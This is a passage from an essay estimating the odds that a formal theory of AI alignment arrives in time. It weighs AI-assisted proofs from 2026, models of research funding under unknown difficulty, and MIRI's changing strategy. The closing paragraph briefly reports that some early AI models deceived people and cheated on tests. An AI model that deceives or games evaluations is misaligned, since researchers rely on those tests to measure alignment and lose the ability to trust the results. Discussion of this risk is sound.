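The whole chain can now be worked through once. Start with the 7% chance of a formal theory within ten years, at a half-life of 100 years and with no speed-up. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the theory captures the right notion and, if it does, a 40% chance that it applies to the systems people build. Those two guesses multiply to 20%, the same as Dewey's first estimate. The result is

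0.067 × 0.5 × 0.4 ≈ 0.013

or about 1.3%. If the work goes ten times faster, the first number becomes 0.5 and the result is 10%.

Chained estimates like this one are often too low because people forget that each probability should assume the earlier steps succeeded. If researchers manage to formalize "goal" within ten years, the subject is unusually tractable, and the later steps will probably be easier too. Raising both later probabilities to 70% increases the result from 1.3% to 3.3%. A theory can also help even if a later step fails, for example by showing that a popular safety plan can't work.

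### What AI-written proofs change

The result depends most on the tenfold speed-up, and the best argument for such a speed-up comes from what AI did in mathematics in 2026. On 6 October OpenAI released results on hundreds of open problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes one of them, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, it is NP-hard to get even slightly closer to the best answer than a standard approximation does, which in practice means that no known method can do it quickly. The proof came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets computers check mathematical arguments.

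The Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. This 1859 conjecture concerns where a certain function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it with the company's model Claude and released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, independent mathematicians used several proof-checkers to confirm that every step was valid.

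The October release also has a count of the attempts, which the history of formalization lacks. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model produced results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried. It fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of all the problems. If open problems have a half-life of 100 years, mathematicians would take almost nine years to settle that share. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

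Forecasts made shortly before these proofs were far too cautious. Williams reports that expert forecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis might come in 2050. The historical half-life implies less than a 1% chance that any one conjecture will be settled in a given year, so it would have been an even worse guide, and it is now out of date for precise problems.

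It is much less clear that the same is true of vague questions, because nobody can check a definition the way a computer checks a proof. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from a definition, but not that the definition captures what people meant. Even with a conjecture, somebody has to read the statement in Lean and confirm that it is the one mathematicians had in mind. This can be easy when the statement is short, and Leech and colleagues note that the statement of one of the October results, about the same function as the Riemann hypothesis, is only nine lines long. But when someone proposes a definition of a goal, there is no agreed statement to compare it with.

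AI might still help people invent definitions. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (August 2026) divided AI's mathematical results into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. It reported no example yet of an AI developing a substantial new conceptual framework, but guessed that an AI would do so "sooner rather than later".

The October results already fit that description less well. Only 78 of the 372 were counterexamples. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for years, wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", meaning a mathematical way of encoding information. Inventing concepts and proving theorems are related skills. Andrew Wiles, for example, had to develop numerous new tools to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, according to Physics World. However, the new code was good enough if it made the proof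 work, while researchers who propose a definition of "goal" have no such test.

People also still choose much of the direction. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account of the discovery. Alpöge began with an easier version of the problem and steered the work towards a setting where two ideas might combine, and Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end.

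AI has begun to pose questions too. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes cases in which algorithms formulated a conjecture, proved it and verified the proof with minimal human help. But a new conjecture is already precise, so formulating one is some way from making a vague notion exact. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, urges mathematicians to decide for themselves which mathematics is worth doing. The argument is mainly about who should choose, and it would hold even if AI could choose well.

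Reports from agent foundations are less encouraging. A researcher answering the LessWrong question *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* wrote that their team found language models most useful as a better search engine. The models could occasionally finish a technical proof by combining known facts, but they were "almost always useless" for anything novel. A later reply described newer models as clear upgrades at the tasks that earlier ones already did fairly well, but reached no conclusion about new theory. These are the impressions of one small team, and they seem to date from before the proofs of October and November.

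AI is more useful to alignment researchers once the definitions exist. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, describes how the safety start-up Resolution translated a difficult theorem from geometry into Lean, as groundwork for studying how trained networks generalize to new data. A researcher and several AI agents first wrote a 112-page plan that closely followed the existing literature. Agents then carried it out in about a week, for an estimated $135,000. Researchers call this "autoformalization", but it starts from mathematics that is already exact, so it doesn't replace an intuitive notion with a definition.

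If AI speeds up only part of the work, the rest limits the total gain. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) estimates being about 50% more productive with AI. AI can often do in minutes what used to take hours, but it is good at only some parts of doing mathematics and still bad at others. If instant help with one part of a job makes the whole job 50% faster, that part used to take a third of the time. To make the whole job ten times faster, AI would have to remove nine tenths of the work.

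Suppose half the work of formalizing a notion is choosing definitions and half is proving things about them. Making proofs instant would then double the speed of formalization. At a half-life of 100 years, the chance of success within ten years would rise from 7% to 13%, and the result of the whole chain from 1.3% to 2.6%.

That may underestimate the gain, because faster proofs could also change how people choose definitions. A researcher who learns within an hour that a definition has an absurd consequence can drop it and try another, testing dozens in the time one used to take. A tenfold speed-up is therefore possible, but so far there is more evidence for it in proving theorems than in finding the right definitions.

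Faster research may also bring dangerous systems sooner, leaving theorists less time to work on alignment. If AI makes all AI research ten times faster, theorists will do ten years of work in one year but have only a tenth of the time. They gain only if AI speeds up their work more than it speeds up the rest of AI research.

### What a small chance is worth

A chance of a few per cent can still justify the work because, as aysja argued, rare successes can be worth a great deal. A donor needs to know how much an extra year of research raises the chance of success, which is difficult to estimate when nobody knows how hard the problem is.

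Owen Cotton-Barratt studied this in a series of posts that began with the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. That post covers problems ranging from proving the Goldbach conjecture to building an economical fusion reactor. In a follow-up, Cotton-Barratt emphasises comparing what would happen with and without extra investment, since other people may solve the problem anyway.

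Someone with very little idea of a problem's difficulty might think it as likely to need between 1,000 and 2,000 years of one researcher's work as between 2,000 and 4,000. Each doubling of the total work then has about the same chance of solving the problem. Economists call this pattern logarithmic returns, and Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Project overview*, uses it to estimate the benefits of investment in many fields. If each doubling has a small chance q of success, and people have already done x researcher-years of work, the chance that one more year solves the problem is about

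q / (x ln 2)

Multiplying this by V, the value of a solution, gives the expected value of the extra year. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) derives a formula for the expected benefit of each dollar and compares it to a well-known way of ranking charitable causes by scale, tractability and neglectedness. In the simple version here, V is scale and q is tractability. Neglectedness is 1/x, because an extra year matters more when few people have worked on the problem.

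For example, take some invented numbers. Suppose researchers have done 500 years of work, each doubling of that work has a 2% chance of success, a solution is worth $100 billion, and a year of research costs $200,000. One more year has about a 1 in 17,000 chance of solving the problem, so it is worth about $5.8 million, or 29 times its cost. Further research is worth funding until the total reaches about 14,400 researcher-years, at a total cost of $2.9 billion, when an extra year is worth only the $200,000 it costs.

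In this model the best total budget is Vq / ln 2, which is proportional to the chance of success. If someone lowers their estimate of that chance to a fifth of what it was, the best budget also falls to a fifth, or about $580 million in the example. That could still be much more than the field receives.

People can easily overestimate the value of extra work if they are too sure how hard the problem is. Suppose a donor can add 10 researcher-years to a field that will do 1,000 anyway. If the donor is certain that the problem needs between 950 and 1,050 researcher-years, with every number in that range equally likely, the extra work has a 10% chance of turning failure into success. If the problem might need anything from 100 to 100,000, with every doubling equally likely, the chance is only about 0.14%.

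A deadline also limits how much money can achieve. Hiring ten times as many researchers won't necessarily make the work go ten times as fast, because some of them will need results that the others haven't found yet.

Dewey's advice to Open Philanthropy shows how a funder might act on a low probability. Despite the 10% estimate, Dewey wanted to fund at least some of this research, because other funders were likely to neglect it and continuing it would show whether it deserved more funding. Dewey thought MIRI was already about the right size for this purpose, and felt ambivalent about funding its growth.

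### Whose confidence should fall

The base rate should lower a person's confidence in alignment only as far as that confidence depends on a formal theory arriving in time. Suppose three people each gave theory a 50% chance of making AI safe because of its famous past successes, and now lower this to 2.6%, the chain's result if the work goes twice as fast. They disagree about how likely other methods are to be enough.

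| Chance that other methods are enough | Overall confidence before | Overall confidence after |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 53% | 7% |
| 40% | 70% | 42% |
| 70% | 85% | 71% |

The table assumes that theory is equally likely to succeed whether or not the other methods work. The person who expects little from other methods loses nearly all their confidence, while the person who expects a lot remains fairly optimistic.

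MIRI's view was close to the one in the first row. In 2017, Dewey understood its staff to think that other alignment research was very unlikely to make up for a lack of progress on theory. Much of the historical argument also came from MIRI, through Muehlhauser and Soares, but MIRI has since become pessimistic about whether progress will come in time. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI (2024) called it "very unlikely" that the alignment field could make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. It made public communication and policy its new priority but continued to support some technical research. In December 2024, it wrote that progress had been "far too slow" to prevent a disaster.

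A person can make that change and still value theory. In its April 2024 newsletter, MIRI expressed some hope for an international agreement to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. With a half-life of 100 years, an agreement that extended a ten-year deadline to fifty years would raise the chance of a formal theory from 7% to 29%. Doubling the speed of research while keeping the ten-year deadline would raise it only to 13%.

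People with evidence about agency itself should adjust the base rate for it. Suppose someone starts from 13% and thinks the existing theorems about simple agents are four times as likely in a world where a good theory arrives within ten years as in one where it doesn't. Their estimate should rise to 37%. Someone persuaded that reasoning is messy should go below 13%.

Researchers who rely on experiments with trained models have little reason to change their minds because of the history of formalization. They need evidence about the models, and in 2026 that evidence was mixed. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* describes more capable models as better aligned, but Leike conceded that some early models had deceived people or cheated on tests. Such cheating makes good results harder to trust, since researchers also use tests to measure alignment.
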